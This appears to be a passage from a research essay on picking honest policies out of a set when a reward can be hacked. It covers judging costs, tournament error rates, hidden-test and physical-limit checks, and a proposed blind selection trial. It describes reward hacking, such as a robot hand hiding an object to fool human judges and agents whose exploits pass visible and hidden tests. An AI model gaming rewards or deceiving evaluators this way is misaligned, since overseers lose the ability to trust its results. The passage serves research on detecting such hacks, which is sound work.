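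People can also make systematic mistakes. In a 2017 experiment, people judged how well a simulated robot hand grasped an object, and the hand learned to hide the object from view instead of grasping it. Ten policies that used this trick would all look good to the people judging them.

How many policies a person can compare depends on what they have to look at. Ten one-minute videos of a walking robot are manageable. Comparing ten compilers as long as the genuine one would mean reading 79,000 lines of code. Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark because agents already write more code than developers can review. None of these studies measured how much worse people's choices get as the set grows, so there is no well-supported limit on its size.

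### How many comparisons a set needs

A judge who can tell whether a single policy is acceptable needs few inspections to find an honest one. If a share $q$ of the policies is honest and the judge inspects them in random order, it takes about $1/q$ inspections on average, which is two or three when 43 per cent are honest and about six when 17.5 per cent are.

A judge who can only say which of two policies is better can pick the best of $n$ policies through a knock-out tournament, which takes $n-1$ comparisons. If the judge is sometimes wrong, the best policy can lose, and the risk grows with the number of rounds. The table gives results for a judge who is right 75 per cent of the time, as in Coste and colleagues' tests with noisy labels. It also shows the effect of settling each match by a majority of 15 independent votes.

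| Policies | Judgements, one vote per match | Chance that the best wins | Judgements, 15 votes per match | Chance that the best wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | at least 56% | 30 | at least 96% |
| 10 | 9 | at least 31% | 135 | at least 93% |
| 100 | 99 | at least 13% | 1,485 | at least 88% |

Extra votes correct random mistakes but not shared ones. If all 15 voters see the robots only as dots on a map, they will all miss the broken vase. Showing the voters different evidence, such as the route, the parcel and the garden, would probably help more than adding voters who see the same thing.

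A good question can also eliminate many policies at once. If the customer says that no route may cross the grass, every lawn route is eliminated. If each question halves the set, a reliable judge needs to give only about $\log_2 n$ answers, which is 4 for ten policies and 7 for a hundred. Lee and colleagues use a single label to choose between two classifiers, which is the smallest case. To ask such questions, the judge or the designer must know which features the policies share. A reasonable estimate for ten policies is therefore between 4 and 9 answers from a reliable judge, and more than a hundred from an unreliable one.

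### Choosing by a second measure

A second measure can be used to pick out the intended behaviour if the exploit doesn't affect that measure. Selecting on the hidden tests would have picked the genuine compiler, which scored 43 per cent on them while the exploit scored zero. In Prasad and colleagues' tasks scored by accuracy, the typical difference between public and hidden scores was 25 percentage points for hacked solutions and half a point for the others. The judges who labelled the hacks could see the hidden scores, though, so this is not an independent test of the measure.

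The designer can sometimes calculate the best result possible without cheating. Hari and colleagues estimated the shortest time in which the hardware could do each calculation, and flagged any kernel that ran more than 10 per cent faster. In Rocks and Diamonds, no policy can earn more than 100 points in 100 steps without cheating, so a score of 104 proves that something is wrong. Such a limit cannot catch an exploit that scores below it, such as a policy that earns 80 points by cheating.

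*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of coding tasks, reports three hacks that passed the hidden tests as well as the visible ones. In each case, the agent relied on a rule of thumb that did not solve the general problem. Zhao and colleagues warn that their hidden tests are finite, so a small difference between the visible and hidden scores does not prove that a program is correct.

The designer could put the second measure in the reward. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of this by showing the agents tests that combined several features. For the database, the difference between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, but for the compiler it grew by 25 points. Once agents train on a measure, they can also learn to exploit it. Some measures, such as a week of real deliveries, are too slow or expensive to use in training but practical for ten finished policies. A set of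 policies has an advantage in these cases, provided that the designer doesn't use the measure so often that it becomes another target.

### A blind selection trial

An experiment could directly test whether people can pick out the intended behaviour. One team would plant a fault in a reward and train sets of ten policies, with exactly one honest and competent policy in each set. A second team, unaware of the fault, would choose a policy from each set. The researchers would then score the chosen policies on the intended reward.

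Picking at random would succeed 10 per cent of the time. If people could find the honest policy half the time, 20 sets would be enough to distinguish their choices from random ones. They would have about a 98 per cent chance of getting at least 6 right, compared with about 1 per cent for random choice. Separate groups, each given the same amount of time, could choose by watching the policies, answering preference questions or using a second measure. Repeating the trial with sets of 3 and 30 would show how quickly accuracy falls as the number of policies grows.

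Researchers could already run a cheap first test with Terminal Wrench. They would show programmers a hack and a legitimate solution to the same task, both of which passed the automatic checks, and ask the programmers which they would keep.

The trial also needs a group that uses the cautious approach, spending the same number of hours correcting the reward and then training a single policy. To compare this fairly with a diverse set, the researchers would have to multiply the selectors' success rate by the chance that a set contains an honest policy. If selectors succeed 80 per cent of the time and 65 per cent of sets contain an honest policy, the designer ends up with an honest policy 52 per cent of the time. If a common cause leaves an honest policy in only 20 per cent of sets, the figure is 16 per cent.

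Some of the sets should contain no honest policy, and some should come from a correct reward. The selectors would need the options "none of these" and "any of these", because in practice they won't know how many of the policies are honest.
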